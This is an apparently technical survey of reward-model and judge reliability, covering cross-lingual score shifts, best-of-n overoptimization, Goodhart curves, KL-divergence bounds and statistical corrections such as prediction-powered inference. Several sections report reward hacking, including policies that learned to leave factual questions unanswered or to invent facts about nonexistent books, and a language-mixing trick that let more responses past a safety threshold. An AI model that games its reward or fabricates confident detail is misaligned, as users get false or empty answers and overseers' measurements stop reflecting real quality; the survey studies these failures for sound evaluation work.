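### Correct rankings with unreliable scores

A reward model can lose ranking accuracy on new data without losing calibration, or the reverse. When LeVine and colleagues translated only the source texts, accuracy fell by two points but calibration improved.

Zhou and colleagues found the opposite problem: the ranking of responses held across languages, but the level of the scores shifted. For each scorer and category of prompt, they set one threshold at the median score and applied it to every language. For the reward models, the share of responses above the threshold differed between languages by up to 43 percentage points. The difference reached 34 points even where pairwise accuracy exceeded 95%. The responses had the same meaning in every language, so differences in quality are unlikely to explain this.

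In one example, a user asks why free speech leads to hate speech. In both English and Ukrainian, a reward model correctly scored a response that challenged the premise above one that accepted it. But the worse response scored -4.51 in English, below the threshold, and 3.57 in Ukrainian, above it. Pairwise accuracy does not reflect this shift in scores because both responses in a pair are in the same language, so the shift cancels, just as the arbitrary offset for a prompt does. The shift would not affect best-of-n within one language, but it could cause a safety filter to let through harmful responses in some languages.

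Languages with less text on the web tended to get higher scores. For the reward models, the rank correlation between a language's share of a large web crawl and its average score was -0.81. Scores were higher where the underlying model assigned the text a lower probability, but this did not explain the whole difference between languages. The problem persisted with two other judges, GPT-4.1-mini and a version of Qwen3 that reasons before answering, where the gap in acceptance was 14 to 33 points.

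Setting a separate threshold for each language would help with ordinary text but would create a weakness with text that mixes languages. When Zhou and colleagues put Hindi content inside English sentences, a language detector labelled 44% of the prompts as English. English had the lower threshold, so the share of responses that passed rose from 50% to 75%.

Changes in confidence may also matter for training. *Reward Auditor* (2025) measured how much accuracy reward models lost when their inputs were changed slightly, and found no significant correlation between that loss and the win rates of policies trained with those models (-0.261, p = 0.47). A measure based on the whole distribution of confidence did predict the win rates. But the p-value is what a correlation of this size would give with only ten reward models, which is too few to rule out a substantial effect of accuracy.

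### Explicit and implicit reward models

How a reward model calculates its score also affects which changes it can withstand. An explicit reward model is the usual kind, with a layer that outputs the score. An implicit reward model is a language model whose own probabilities provide the score:

score = β × ln(probability of the response under the trained model / probability under the original model)

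Any language model trained with DPO can serve as an implicit reward model. If training doubles the probability of a response, the response's score is β × ln 2, or about 0.69β, where β is a fixed number.

In *Why Is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?*, Razin, Lin and colleagues (2025) trained both types from the same six language models, with 1 to 8 billion parameters, and the same Bradley–Terry loss. One training set had 2,000 pairs of chat responses from UltraFeedback, and the other had 1,000 pairs of mathematics solutions from RewardMATH. GPT-4.1 paraphrased and translated the responses in the chat test. The table gives average accuracy in percent, where guessing would score 50.

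| Test | Explicit, trained on chat | Implicit, trained on chat | Explicit, trained on mathematics | Implicit, trained on mathematics |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chat | 75.2 | 64.6 | 48.7 | 47.5 |
| Chat, paraphrased | 68.7 | 57.9 | 46.7 | 43.3 |
| Chat, in French | 64.5 | 61.6 | 48.4 | 47.5 |
| Chat, in Spanish | 66.2 | 61.2 | 48.5 | 46.2 |
| Mathematics, RewardMATH | 59.4 | 59.3 | 97.1 | 97.2 |
| Mathematics, RewardBench | 51.3 | 73.7 | 98.8 | 51.5 |
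| Code, RewardBench | 75.4 | 83.0 | 60.4 | 74.0 |

Accuracy fell most when the domain changed. Explicit and implicit reward models trained on mathematics were both 97% accurate on held-out problems from the same collection, but no better than guessing on chat. After training on chat, explicit models did better on every version of the chat test, while implicit models did better on code and on one of the two mathematics tests.

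Razin and colleagues propose that implicit reward models depend too heavily on particular words. Training such a model raises the probability of the words in the preferred response. Because the probabilities of possible next words add up to 1, other words that would fit there, including synonyms, can become less likely. A paraphrase of a good response can therefore score lower after training.

Words do not compete in this way in an explicit reward model. Let h be the list of numbers that represents a prompt and response inside the model. If training changes only the scoring layer, one step on a pair of responses changes the score of a new response in proportion to:

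h(new) · (h(preferred) - h(rejected))

The dot product multiplies the two lists number by number and adds the results. A paraphrase usually has a representation similar to the original's, so its score moves in the same direction.

In a small experiment, explicit and implicit reward models learned to prefer answers such as "A truthful reply is yes" to answers such as "My judgement: no". Both types reached 100% accuracy on these wordings. The researchers then tested them on pairs with new wordings, such as "My response would be certainly" and "I lean toward nope". The explicit models were still 100% accurate, but the implicit models were right only about 2% of the time, far worse than guessing.

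The results for real chat responses support this explanation less well. Paraphrasing lowered accuracy by almost the same amount for both types, 6.5 points for explicit reward models and 6.7 for implicit ones. Translation into French lowered it more for explicit reward models, by 10.7 points against 3.0. Explicit reward models were more accurate on the altered responses mainly because they were already more accurate on the unaltered ones. Razin and colleagues argue that this initial gap has the same cause, since even ordinary test responses use different words from the training responses. This is plausible, but it doesn't explain why implicit reward models did better on code, which they leave open.

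The researchers ruled out one competing explanation, that an implicit reward model has the harder job of learning to write good responses as well as recognise them. They trained both types of reward model to recognise routes through a network that visit every point once and return to the start. The implicit reward models identified the valid route in 99.3% of test pairs but could not produce any valid routes.

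Rewording also affects explicit reward models. *reWordBench* (2025) found that small changes that should not affect the ranking made all the leading reward models it tested less reliable. Adding a regularisation term in training made their scores more consistent.

### Different preferences for the same answer

*RMGAP* (Zhou and Li, 2026) tests whether reward models adjust when the criterion changes. Each of its 1,097 cases has four responses that differ in formality, length, technicality, objectivity and structure. For each response, a language model wrote a prompt that made that response the best of the four. Each prompt also has two paraphrases. In a case about defining armed robbery, one prompt asks for a precise legal definition and another asks for an explanation for a teenagers' safety workshop.

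None of the 24 reward models and judges tested did well. Skywork-Reward-V2-Qwen3-8B had the highest pairwise accuracy, at 69.97%. The highest best-of-4 accuracy was 49.27%, from a much larger language model prompted to rank all four responses; guessing would score 25%. Best-of-4 accuracy may be lower only because the right response has to beat three others instead of one.

The Skywork reward model was among the scorers that did well on the translated benchmark in *CroCo*, but handling new languages well evidently did not make it good at following a reader's stated preferences.

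The test also measured how often a scorer ranked the four responses identically for all three wordings of a prompt. Skywork did so 57.95% of the time and the larger language model only 16.34%, though their accuracy was almost the same. The measure is strict, since swapping the two worst responses counts as a failure even though it would not change a best-of-4 choice. Still, Skywork's rankings depended much less on phrasing.

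Zhou and Li checked a fifth of the cases by hand, but language models wrote all the responses and all the tailored prompts, and no users said which responses they preferred. Without agreement figures for human readers, it is unclear how far above 70% a good scorer could get. Zhou and Li also did not train policies with these reward models.

### Quality classifiers in unfamiliar languages

A scorer can transfer well to a new language if the cues it learned still predict the outcome there. In *Toward Cross-Lingual Quality Classifiers for Multilingual Pretraining Data Selection*, Turki, Sabolčec and colleagues (2026) tested this for classifier-based quality filtering, using trusted collections that included answers to exam questions and encyclopaedic writing. They filtered French web pages with classifiers trained on different languages, trained a 1-billion-parameter model on each selection,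 and measured each model's average accuracy over eight French tests.

| Languages the classifier learned from | Rank correlation with the French classifier | Accuracy of the trained model |
|---|---|---|
| No filter | | 39.54% |
| French | 1.00 | 40.89% |
| Romance languages except French | 0.71 | 40.59% |
| Swedish, Danish, Norwegian and Icelandic | 0.88 | 41.51% |

The Nordic classifier did at least as well as the French one without learning from any French examples. Its 0.6-point lead is weak evidence that it was better, since changing the random seed used to sample the classifier's training data shifted French results by 0.8 points.

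Turki and colleagues suggest that the Romance classifier agreed less with the French one because it had learned grammatical patterns that don't quite fit French. But it also learned from a larger mixture of trusted sources than the other two classifiers, which could equally explain the difference. The lower agreement hardly affected the trained model.

The successful transfer doesn't mean that quality looks the same in every language. The classifiers worked from embeddings produced by a model that had already been trained on roughly 100 languages, so French was new only to the classifiers. The researchers acknowledge that the classifiers may also have recognised formatting that the trusted sources share across languages. That formatting indicates quality only while good pages have it and bad ones don't, so a bad page rewritten in the style of Wikipedia could score well.

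The Nordic classifier gave French pages such low scores that a page needed only 0.027 out of 1 to be in the top tenth. The low scores did no harm because the researchers kept a fixed share of pages. A threshold of 0.5 would have discarded more than 90% of the French pages.

Training one classifier on many languages improved results over a single-language classifier by 1.0 point in Spanish and 0.5 in both Chinese and Arabic, but lowered them by 0.25 in French. The paper's abstract reports a gain of 1.2 points for French, but in that comparison the share of pages kept also rose from 10% to 15%.

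### Testing on held-out groups

A random split puts examples from every domain, source model and language into both the training and test data, so it measures how well the scorer does on new examples from familiar groups. To estimate how the scorer will do on an unfamiliar group, a team can leave one group out of training, test on it, and repeat this for each of the others. For example, before using the scorer in Portuguese, the support team could train it on English and Spanish replies and test it on French ones.

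The team should look at the result for each group, because an average can hide a failure in one of them. If 80% of the test replies are in English and the scorer gets 85% of those right but only 60% of the rest, its overall accuracy is still 80%. The number of groups also matters, because thousands of replies in three languages give a precise result for those three but only a rough idea of what to expect in a fourth.

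Accuracy on a new group also depends on how hard its examples are. *SoliReward* (2025), a reward model for generated videos, was 78.48% accurate on held-out examples from its own data and 80.08% accurate on videos from other generators. The new examples may have been easier to judge. A fairer test compares the scorer with one trained on the new group, as Turki and colleagues did with their French classifier.

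Some scorers transfer to models they were not calibrated on. *Calibrated Decision Rewards* (2026) calibrated a scorer on answers from four language models and then used it to train a fifth. Over 100 training steps, the average reward stayed 4 to 6 percentage points below the true share of correct answers, even as the fifth model's answers changed. But *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models* (2026) found that judges trained to reason before scoring were generally worse at training policies than judges that gave only a verdict, even though the reasoning judges were more accurate on a fixed test. The paper suggests that the reasoning judges generalized less well to the policies' new responses, but it did not test this.

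The held-out group has to differ from the training data in the way that new data is expected to. Holding out a language shows little about how the scorer will handle responses from a new source model. Splitting the existing data can't test a new criterion, because every label follows the old one, so the team would have to grade some responses again under the new criterion.

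## What stronger selection does to agreement

A scorer can become less reliable even when the prompts, the policy and the criterion stay the same, because selecting on the score changes which responses are used. The highest-scored of 100 responses probably has an unusually large error in its favour compared with a randomly chosen response.

### Independent normal errors

Suppose a response's score is its outcome plus an error, s = o + z, where o and z are independent and both follow a standard normal distribution. Because o and z have the same distribution and enter the sum in the same way, each accounts on average for half of any given score:

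expected outcome = s / 2

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, prove the general version for normal errors. When both averages are zero, it is:

expected outcome = s × outcome variance / (outcome variance + error variance)

The highest of 100 draws from a standard normal distribution is about 2.51 on average. The scores have a standard deviation of sqrt(2), so the top score among 100 responses averages about 3.55, and the response that gets it has an expected outcome of 1.77. Choosing by the outcomes themselves would have given 2.51. (All of these figures are in standard deviations of the outcome.)

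A team that took the score at face value would expect an outcome twice as good as the one it got. *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (Khalaf, Mayrink Verdun and colleagues, 2025) compares this to the winner's curse in auctions, where the highest bidder tends to be someone who overestimated the item's value.

Selecting from more responses still improves the expected outcome. With 1,000 responses, the top score averages 4.58 and its expected outcome is 2.29. The gap between score and outcome grows from 1.77 to 2.29, but recovery stays at 71%. The improvement is slow even with perfect choice, where *From Curiosity to Caution* (2026) shows it can grow no faster than sqrt(2 log n).

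### Errors that make harder selection harmful

A very high score can come from a good response or from a large error, and which is more likely depends on how quickly errors become rarer as they get larger. For example, suppose half of all responses are correct (outcome 1) and half are wrong (outcome 0). The table gives the chance that a response with a given score is correct, for four kinds of error.

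| Errors | Score of 2 | Score of 3 | Score of 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | 82% | 92% | Over 99.9% |
| Laplace | 73% | 73% | 73% |
| Cauchy (heavy-tailed) | 71% | 67% | 55% |
| Normal, with twice the spread for wrong responses | 67% | 45% | Under 0.1% |

With normal errors, each extra unit of error is rarer by a larger factor than the last, so as scores rise, a wrong response is less and less likely to match a correct one. With Laplace errors, each extra unit is rarer by the same factor, so beyond a certain point a higher score adds no information. Cauchy errors have heavy tails. An error of 10 is only slightly rarer than an error of 9, so an extreme score provides almost no information about the response. In the last row, wrong responses produce nearly all of the extreme scores.

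*Whether or Where?* (Gui, Shao and colleagues, 2026) proves that these patterns hold whenever outcomes have an upper limit. As n grows, best-of-n keeps improving with normal errors and levels off with Laplace errors. With heavy-tailed errors it eventually falls back to the average of a random choice, and with unequal spread it can fall below that.

Good pairwise accuracy does not rule out such a decline. In one simulation, harder selection lowered the outcome even though the scores ordered about 83% of pairs correctly. Accuracy is an average over all responses, but with n = 64, nearly half of the selected responses come from the top 1% of scores. A fault confined to that 1% would barely affect the accuracy.

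### How far best-of-n moves from the original model

To compare selection with training, researchers need a common measure of how strongly each one optimises the score. They usually use the KL divergence from the original model, which takes responses from the new policy and averages:

log(probability under the new policy / probability under the original model)

For best-of-n this has a simple formula. Let u be the share of the original model's responses that score below a given response. If there are no ties, best-of-n is n × u^(n-1) times as likely to return that response as the original model is to write it. The logarithm is log n + (n - 1) log u, and log u averages -1/n over the selected responses, so:

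KL divergence = log n - (n - 1)/n

Ties can only lower the figure, so the formula is an upper bound. It gives 0.64 for n = 4, 3.17 for n = 64, and only about 10 even for n = 60,000. By geometric mean, the selected responses are 1.9 times as likely under selection as under the original model for n = 4, and 24 times as likely for n = 64.

### The first measured curves

Goodhart's law is usually stated as "when a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." Gao and colleagues measured how this happens with reward models. Collecting enough human judgements would have cost too much, so they used a reward model with 6 billion parameters in place of humans and treated its "gold" score as the true outcome. They labelled 100,000 pairs of responses with this model, used most of the labels to train smaller reward models with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, and then optimised a policy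 against each one.

The small reward model's score kept rising, while the gold score rose and then fell. With d as the square root of the KL divergence, two formulas fitted the gain in gold score:

best-of-n: gain = d × (α - β × d)

reinforcement learning: gain = d × (α - β × log d)

Here α describes the initial improvement and β the later decline, and each method has its own values for both. For best-of-n, the gain peaks at d = α/(2β). If α were 1 and β were 0.25, the peak would be at d = 2, which corresponds to an n of about 150. The researchers chose the best-of-n formula using data up to n = 1,000, and it then correctly predicted the results up to n = 60,000.

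Larger reward models had a smaller β, so the policy reached a higher gold score before the decline. More training data also helped, though less predictably. With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, reward models of every size did little better than chance. Going from 2,000 comparisons to 8,000 helped, but training on the same 2,000 four times did not. A larger policy gained less from optimisation because it started out better, but its gold score peaked at almost the same KL divergence.

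Gao and colleagues attribute the fall in gold score mainly to distribution shift, since stronger optimisation produces responses unlike those in the reward model's training data. Independent normal errors cannot explain the fall.

The gold scorer also makes mistakes. One prompt was the riddle "What is full of holes but still holds water?" At n = 10 the selected answer was a sponge, with a gold score of 0.48. At n = 100 it was a sentence about tornadoes, which scored -0.34. At n = 30,000 it was a description of a pothole, which scored 0.55, higher than the sponge. The curves therefore show how the scores of two reward models diverge, and any error that both models share would not appear in them.

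### How the peak depends on the amount of data

Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, supply the missing formula for data. In their idealised model, outcomes are independent and normal with standard deviation σ, and the only information about them comes from M comparisons. They prove that no method of choosing can beat this limit:

gain ≤ σ × sqrt(2 × min(K, log(1 + 2pM)))

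K is the KL divergence and p is the share of all possible responses that are relevant to a given prompt. When K is the smaller of the two terms, the limit rises with stronger optimisation. Once K exceeds the other term, only more comparisons can raise the limit.

The tests used a 70-billion-parameter gold scorer, reward models with 0.6 to 4 billion parameters, and values of n up to 8,192. As the number of comparisons, M, increased from 600 to 300,000, the peak gold score grew roughly in line with sqrt(log M). By that formula, going from 600 comparisons to about 10,000 raises the peak as much as going from 10,000 to 300,000.

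For the smallest reward model, log M fitted the results about as well as sqrt(log M), so the exact formula is uncertain. But both fitted far better than M or sqrt(M), which is good evidence that the benefit of extra data shrinks quickly. Aouad and colleagues did not run tests with human preferences or with policies that undergo training, and left both to future work.

### Other shapes the curve can take

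Khalaf and colleagues describe four ways the outcome can change as selection gets stronger, and rising then falling is one of them. The four differ in whether the average outcome rises or falls with the score among the lowest-scoring responses and among the highest-scoring ones.

| Among the lowest scores | Among the highest scores | Effect of increasing n |
|---|---|---|
| Outcome rises | Outcome rises | Steady improvement |
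| Outcome rises | Outcome falls | Improvement, then decline |
| Outcome falls | Outcome rises | Decline, then improvement |
| Outcome falls | Outcome falls | Decline from the start |

They also claim to prove that the curve can never change direction more than once, which is too strong. Suppose the correct responses are those between the 50th and 90th percentiles of score, plus those in the top 0.1%. Best-of-n then picks a correct response 40% of the time with n = 1, 61% with n = 3, 5% with n = 45 and 63% with n = 1,000. Gui and colleagues prove a weaker rule, that as n increases, the outcome can change direction no more often than it does from the lowest-scored response to the highest. A team that stops increasing n at the first decline has found the best value only if the outcome changes direction just once along that ordering.

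In experiments with small reward models trained on up to 80,000 comparisons, Khalaf and colleagues found that the gold score sometimes rose and then fell as selection became stronger. In some other cases, the reward model disagreed with the gold scorer so badly that any selection lowered the gold score.

Declines look less common with larger public reward models. Gui and colleagues examined 13 of them on five tasks with checkable answers, using the pools of 32 responses per prompt that Frick and colleagues had released. In 59 of the 65 combinations of model and task, the top eighth of responses by score was at least as accurate as the average response. All six exceptions were in code generation. With one reward model, Eurus-RM-7B, accuracy peaked at n = 2 and was 5.9 percentage points lower by n = 32. Three others lowered accuracy from the start, by 7.6 to 17.1 points. One was Nemotron 340B,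 the largest reward model in Frick and colleagues' training experiment.

Ordinary measures could detect the failures. Within-prompt ranking accuracy was almost as good as a measure based only on the top scores at identifying the combinations where limiting n would help. But none of these tests went beyond n = 32, and a fault in the top 0.1% of scores has little effect until n approaches 1,000.

### Training that levels off

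Reinforcement learning can also waste much of its effort without making the average outcome worse. Wang, Du and colleagues (2026), in *Rent-Seeking Language Models*, trained small Qwen and Llama policies for 600 steps with reward models that had almost identical accuracy. They calculated the share of the increase in score that a gold scorer did not confirm:

unconfirmed share = 1 - (gain in gold score / gain in score)

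If the reward model's score rises by 1 standard deviation and the gold score rises by 0.4, the unmatched share of the rise is 60%. By the end of training, this share was between 41% and 66%, depending on the policy and the reward model. In the run described most fully, it was 7% at step 50 and 39% at step 600. The gold score in that run peaked at step 370 and then stayed flat.

The gold score ended no more than 0.10 standard deviations below its peak in any of the main runs. Wang and colleagues credit a KL divergence penalty, which kept the policy from moving too far from the original model. Gao and colleagues had found that such a penalty did no better than stopping training early. The two findings are compatible because a policy that has stopped moving can't get much worse.

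The average stayed stable while answers to factual questions became much worse. The Llama reward model favoured responses that looked diligent, such as explanations of how to look something up. Llama policies trained with it answered 2% of simple factual questions correctly, down from 35% before this training, and left 98% unanswered. The Qwen reward model favoured confident detail. When asked about nonexistent books, laws and companies, policies trained with it invented facts 97% to 100% of the time, up from 83% for the original Qwen policy and 95% for the original Llama policy. The average gold score barely reflected these changes because the training prompts rarely included questions of this kind.

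### Why distance alone does not determine the damage

Selection and training both move a policy away from the original model, and Wahi tests whether the KL divergence can serve as a measure of the resulting risk. The framework covers three ways of optimising a score: changing the model's weights, selecting among its responses, and rewriting its instructions.

The KL divergence does limit how much the average error can change. If a scorer's errors all lie within a range of width M, then:

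change in average error ≤ M × sqrt(KL divergence / 2)

When the errors lie within a range of width M = 1, the limit on the change in average error is 0.56 for best-of-4. For best-of-64 the limit is 1.26, which is uninformative because the average can't change by more than 1.

The actual change depends on which way the policy moves. In Wahi's counterexample, a model gives one of three responses with equal probability. All three are worthless, but the scorer wrongly gives the second a 1, so the average overestimate is 0.33.

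| Policy | Probabilities | KL divergence | Average overestimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.33, 0.33, 0.33 | 0 | 0.33 |
| First change | 0.70, 0.15, 0.15 | 0.280 | 0.15 |
| Second change | 0.33, 0.40, 0.27 | 0.013 | 0.40 |

The first change moves the policy about 20 times as far but reduces the overestimate, because it moves probability away from the overrated response.

The true outcome is zero throughout this example, so the error grows but the outcome doesn't get worse. In a second example, with five responses, the outcome does get worse in some cases. When the scorer overrated only rare responses, tightly restricted instruction tuning raised the average outcome from 0.31 to 0.60, while best-of-n with very large n lowered it to about 0.10. When the scorer overrated the most common response instead, the same restricted tuning lowered the outcome to 0.04. Both examples are calculations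 with invented numbers, so they show that these results are possible but not how often they occur.

Of the three methods, changing the instructions is the hardest to control by limiting distance. A team can limit the length of an edit, but one added line can change every response, as the keyword-filled preamble in the contract-review system did. The methods can also compound each other's errors. The formula for best-of-n measures distance from the model with its current instruction, so it leaves out any shift that instruction caused. If a new instruction has already made a kind of response that the reward model overrates common, best-of-n selection will make it even more common.

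### A run in which the gap stayed small

In *Calibrated Decision Rewards*, the average reward stayed slightly below the true share of correct answers throughout training. The policy's accuracy on a 500-problem mathematics test rose from 72.2% to 76.8%, compared with 76.9% after training on the answer key and 72.8% after training on random rewards.

The scorer's calibration is probably not the main reason the gap stayed stable. As a control, the researchers trained the same policy with an ordinary judge built from the same 27-billion-parameter model. The judge's scores were 9 to 13 points too low, a larger error than the scorer's, but they didn't become overestimates either, and accuracy still rose to 75.5%.

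The short training run could explain much of the difference from the other results. Over 100 steps, the policy wrote 25,600 responses, as many as the policies in Wang and colleagues' experiment had written by step 50. At that point, the unconfirmed share in the run they describe was only 7%. The gap in *Calibrated Decision Rewards* might have widened with longer training.

The scorer was also about 15 times the size of the policy, so it could probably detect most of the policy's mistakes. Many of the reward models in Gao and colleagues' experiments were far smaller than the policy they scored. And the scorer assessed only whether a mathematical answer was correct, which leaves less room for style or length to raise the score than assessing general helpfulness does.

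When the researchers changed one of these conditions by training the policy only on problems it usually failed, the scorer became overconfident, giving an average reward of 0.28 when 17% of the answers were correct. The policy still improved, to 74.1%, but by less than with the answer key (75.3%). In a separate check on code, only 74% of the answers that the scorer rated above 0.9 were correct, compared with 87% in mathematics. The researchers suggest that a model reading code without running it cannot identify which unusual inputs will make the code fail. The code problems came from MBPP+, the same collection on which Gui and colleagues found all six of their failures.

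## Combining scores with a small number of measurements

*Calibrated Decision Rewards* tested code and found that its scorer was overconfident about it, which the scores alone could not have revealed. A team that can make only a few such measurements can use them to correct an estimate of average quality or to measure some candidates before choosing among them.

### Correcting an average score

Suppose the support team wants to know what share of its 10,000 replies are correct. Experts grade a random 200, and a scorer estimates the probability that each of the 10,000 is correct. The grades alone give an unbiased but imprecise estimate. The average score is precise, but it may be biased, and scoring more replies would not correct that.

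Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2023), in *Prediction-Powered Inference*, combine the two by using the measured items to estimate the scorer's average error:

estimate = mean score on unmeasured items + mean of (outcome - score) on measured items

If the scores average 0.80 on the 9,800 ungraded replies and 0.79 on the graded ones, and 71% of the graded replies are correct, the average error is 0.71 - 0.79 = -0.08 and the estimate is 0.80 - 0.08 = 0.72. Both samples come from the same population, so their mean scores are equal in expectation and cancel, leaving the mean outcome. The estimate is therefore unbiased however inaccurate the scorer is. Survey statisticians have long used the same formula, which they call the difference estimator.

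The quality of the scorer does affect the precision. With N unmeasured items and n measured ones, the variance of the estimate is:

Var(s)/N + Var(o - s)/n

When scored items are plentiful, the first term is close to zero. If scores and outcomes have the same variance V and correlation ρ, then Var(o - s) is 2V(1 - ρ), compared with V for the outcomes alone. The correction therefore makes the estimate worse whenever ρ is below 0.5.

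Angelopoulos, Duchi and Zrnic (2023), in *PPI++*, fix this with a weight λ:

estimate = mean outcome on measured items + λ × (mean score on unmeasured items - mean score on measured items)

Setting λ to 0 ignores the scores, and setting it to 1 gives the original formula. With plentiful scored items, the variance is:

(Var(o) - 2λ × Cov(o,s) + λ² × Var(s)) / n

The variance of the combined estimate is lowest when λ = Cov(o,s)/Var(s), which reduces it to Var(o) × (1 - ρ²)/n. With that weight, n measurements combined with scores are as precise as n/(1 - ρ²) measurements alone. The table shows how many measurements alone would match the precision of 100 combined with scores. Its unweighted column assumes that outcomes and scores have equal variances.

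| Correlation between scores and outcomes | Unweighted correction | Optimal weight |
|---|---|---|
| 0.27 | 68 | 108 |
| 0.47 | 94 | 128 |
| 0.80 | 250 | 278 |
| 0.95 | 1,000 | 1,026 |

A limited supply of scores lowers these figures slightly. At a correlation of 0.8, combining the team's 200 grades with 9,800 further scores gives the precision of about 536 grades alone, compared with 556 for an unlimited number of scores. The team also has to estimate the best weight from the measured items, so the guarantee that weighting does not make the estimate worse holds only for large samples.

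The 0.47 in the table is the overall correlation from Landesberg's test on 5,000 prompts. It overstated how well the judge performed at best-of-4, but it is relevant to estimating an average over all prompts, where agreement about which prompts have better responses is useful. This advantage mostly disappears when a team compares two versions of a chatbot on the same prompts, because the benefit then depends on the correlation between the differences in score and the differences in outcome. If that correlation is close to Landesberg's within-prompt correlation of 0.27, adding scores to 100 measured prompts gives only about as precise an estimate as 108 measured prompts without scores.

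### Assumptions behind the correction

The most important assumption is that the measured items are a random sample of the population whose average the team wants. Teams are often tempted to grade the replies that look doubtful instead. Suppose 2,000 replies have low scores and 40% of them are correct, while 8,000 have high scores and 90% are correct. The true average is 80%. If the team grades 100 replies from each group and averages all the grades, it gets about 65%. *Designing Service Systems from Textual Evidence* (2026) proves that such bias can persist even with infinitely many human audits. The team can remove it by weighting each group's accuracy by its share of the replies, which gives 0.2 × 40% + 0.8 × 90% = 80%.

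For the same reason, an error measured on typical replies doesn't apply to replies the team selected for their high scores. In the earlier example with independent normal errors, the scores were right on average across all replies but 1.77 standard deviations too high for the highest-scoring of 100. To estimate the quality of a selected set, the team has to measure replies from that set.

The scorer must also not be trained on the measurements used to correct it, because its errors on them would then be unusually small. *Cross-Prediction-Powered Inference* (2023) covers the case where a team has only one small measured set for both training and correction. The method trains several scorers, each on part of the set, and estimates each one's errors on the part left out of its training. This gave more precise estimates than reserving a fixed share of the measurements for training.

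A scorer's bias needs to be measured rather than guessed. Judges often favour long answers, but *When Can You Debias an LLM Judge?* (2026) found that adjusting scores for length helped only when the reference labels did not also favour length. On a collection of machine-written summaries, length correlated at 0.79 with human scores, and adjusting for it made the choice of the best summaries worse. On another collection, with seven answers per prompt, the adjustment lowered the share of the top two answers that were correctly identified from 0.58 to 0.52.

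### Limits on what a judge can save

*Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier* (Dorner, Nastl and Hardt, 2024) proves that a judge's scores add limited precision when the judge is right no more often than the model under evaluation. With 100 random measurements and any number of scores, no unbiased method can give a more precise estimate than 200 random measurements would alone. The result also requires that outcomes and verdicts are binary and that the judge is right at least half the time.

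Suppose a model answers 900 of 1,000 questions correctly, and a judge flags all 100 wrong answers but also 100 correct ones. The judge is right 90% of the time, as often as the model. But half of its flags are false alarms, so the squared correlation between its verdicts and the outcomes is only 0.44. At that correlation, combining 100 measurements with the judge's verdicts gives an estimate as precise as 180 measurements alone.

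A high agreement rate doesn't guarantee that a judge will reduce the number of measurements needed. If 90% of the answers were correct, a judge that passed a random 90% of them would agree with the truth 82% of the time and report the right average. But its verdicts would be uncorrelated with the outcomes, so using it would save no measurements.

Dorner and colleagues calculated how far a judge model could reduce the number of measurements needed on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of knowledge, and on a chat test where GPT-4 stood in for expert raters. With binary verdicts, the judge less than doubled the effective number of measurements, except when leading models judged Llama 2 7B, a much weaker model. Using the judge's probabilities instead of its verdicts helped somewhat, slightly more than doubling the effective number for Llama 3 70B. These models are old, but the limit depends on the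 judge's ability relative to the evaluated model, so it still applies to better judges if the evaluated models improve just as quickly.

A judge can save more when checking an answer is easier than producing it. If the judge makes half as many mistakes as the model, the maximum saving rises from a factor of two to a factor of four. Even a factor of two halves the cost of grading, which may be well worth it.

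Without any correction, a weaker judge can reverse the ranking of better models. Suppose a judge is right on 80 of 100 yes-or-no questions. Two models both get those 80 right, and of the other 20, the first model gets 5 right and the second gets 15. The judge marks right answers to those 20 as wrong and wrong answers as right, so it gives the first model 95% and the second 85%, when their true scores are 85% and 95%.

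### Active testing with a small surrogate

Random sampling isn't the only way to obtain an unbiased average. A team can favour informative items if it knows each item's chance of selection and adjusts for it. In the simplest version, where the same item can come up more than once, each measurement becomes:

weighted loss = loss / (number of items × chance of selecting this item)

If a model's losses on four items are 1, 1, 1 and 5, the average loss is 2. When each item's chance of being sampled is proportional to its loss (1/8, 1/8, 1/8 and 5/8), every loss equals exactly 2 after weighting to correct for the unequal chances, so one measurement is enough to find the average. In practice nobody knows the losses beforehand, so active testing uses a surrogate model to predict them.

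In *Scaling Up Active Testing to Large Language Models*, Berrada, Kossen and colleagues (2025) reduced the computation needed for active testing by using a surrogate language model that saw a few dozen labelled examples in its prompt and needed no further training. They were more likely to select items for labelling when the surrogate's predictions differed from those of the model under evaluation. Across four text-classification tasks with up to 400 labels, the squared error of the estimate was typically 32% lower than with random sampling, so 100 labels chosen this way were about as informative as 147 chosen at random. A surrogate with 7 billion parameters worked well even for evaluating a model ten times larger.

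Active testing did about as well as random sampling when the surrogate was Gemma 3 1B, which got about 25% of the four-choice MMLU questions right, no better than guessing. A bad surrogate does not bias the estimate because the weights correct for whatever sampling probabilities it produces.

Using a surrogate model to choose which examples to label can make the estimate much less precise than random sampling would. On a collection of film-review sentences, using a 70-billion-parameter surrogate to evaluate a model of the same size produced more than three times the squared error of random sampling at 400 labels. The cause was mislabeled sentences, which made up 75% of the 45 sentences with the highest losses. Removing high-loss sentences solved the problem. The surrogate and the evaluated model probably made the same confident predictions on the mislabeled sentences, so the method rarely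 selected them and gave them very large weights when it did.

A team can get a rough estimate of the error by resampling the weighted losses from its own run. Berrada and colleagues found that intervals intended to contain the true error 95% of the time did so 88% of the time.

### Measuring candidates before choosing

The team can't use either of these methods to choose which reply to send, because adding the same correction to every score doesn't change the ranking of the replies. Only measurements that distinguish between the replies can improve the choice.

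When there are few options, such as three instructions used on thousands of questions, the team can correct each option's average score separately. In a simulation in *Designing Service Systems from Textual Evidence*, the judge's scores were informative but overrated some options. Choosing by uncorrected scores alone never found the best option, and more scores would not have helped. Measuring every outcome did find it, but required many measurements. The simulation was built to show this failure, so its 0% success rate is not typical of real judges.

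With thousands of candidates, the team has to decide which ones to measure. Suppose reply A has a reliable predicted quality of 0.8, while the predictions for B and C are 0.7 and 0.2 and could each be off by 0.2. Measuring B could change the choice because its quality might be as high as 0.9. C's prediction is just as uncertain, but its quality would be at most 0.4, so measuring it wouldn't help. PROMST applied the same logic to testing instructions by adding an allowance for uncertainty to each prediction.

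*GPU Forecasters* (Khan, Chen and colleagues, 2026) applied a learned scorer to the search for faster GPU kernels, the small programs that carry out a neural network's calculations. Measuring a kernel means compiling it, checking its output and timing it, which took about 20 seconds for kernels written in Triton and 153 seconds for those in CUDA. The scorer was a language model that took a new kernel and a reference version as input and assigned probabilities to eight ranges of speedup. The search was meant to use the forecast when the scorer was confident and measure the kernel otherwise.

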